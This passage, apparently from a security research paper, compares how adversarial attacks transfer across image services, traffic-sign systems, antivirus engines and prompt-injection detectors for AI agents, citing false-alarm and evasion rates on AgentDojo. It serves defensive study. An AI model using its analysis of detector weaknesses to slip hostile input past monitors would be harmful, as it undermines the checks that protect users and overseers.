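Attacks on open models often transfer to commercial image services but rarely to leading antivirus engines. This may be because an attacker can change every pixel of a photograph slightly without side effects, and so can follow a surrogate's gradient almost exactly, while a malware author has to keep the file working. The traffic sign results fit this explanation, since a sticker has to work from many distances and angles, and few of those attacks transferred to cars.

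Similar training data probably helps attacks succeed on the image services as well. Photographs of dogs look much the same in any large collection, and people agree on what they show. But similar data isn't enough by itself, because the attacks failed on most cars even though stop signs are more uniform than photographs of dogs.

Prompt detectors are closer to malware detectors in this respect. PIGuard failed on AgentDojo much as Vieira and colleagues' model failed on SOREL-20M: both detectors failed on unfamiliar data before anyone tried to evade them. The prompt studies didn't test whether an input altered to fool one detector would also fool another.

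The parts of the system outside the classifier mattered least on the image services, which return the classifier's labels more or less directly. In the cars, the memory changed what counted as a success, and something similar happens with agents. ProtectAI's detector flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs on AgentDojo, but it would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks, because a single false alarm stops a task. With about 3.5 outputs per task, the formula for fake signs gives a close estimate of 71% (1 − 0.699^3.5).

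Both cases occur with malware. As with a hidden sign, one detection is enough to stop a file that has to get past a scanner and then a behavioural detector. An attacker who can send many versions of a file to many customers needs only one to succeed, as with a fake sign. If each version independently has a 2% chance of evading the product, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 50 versions will get through.
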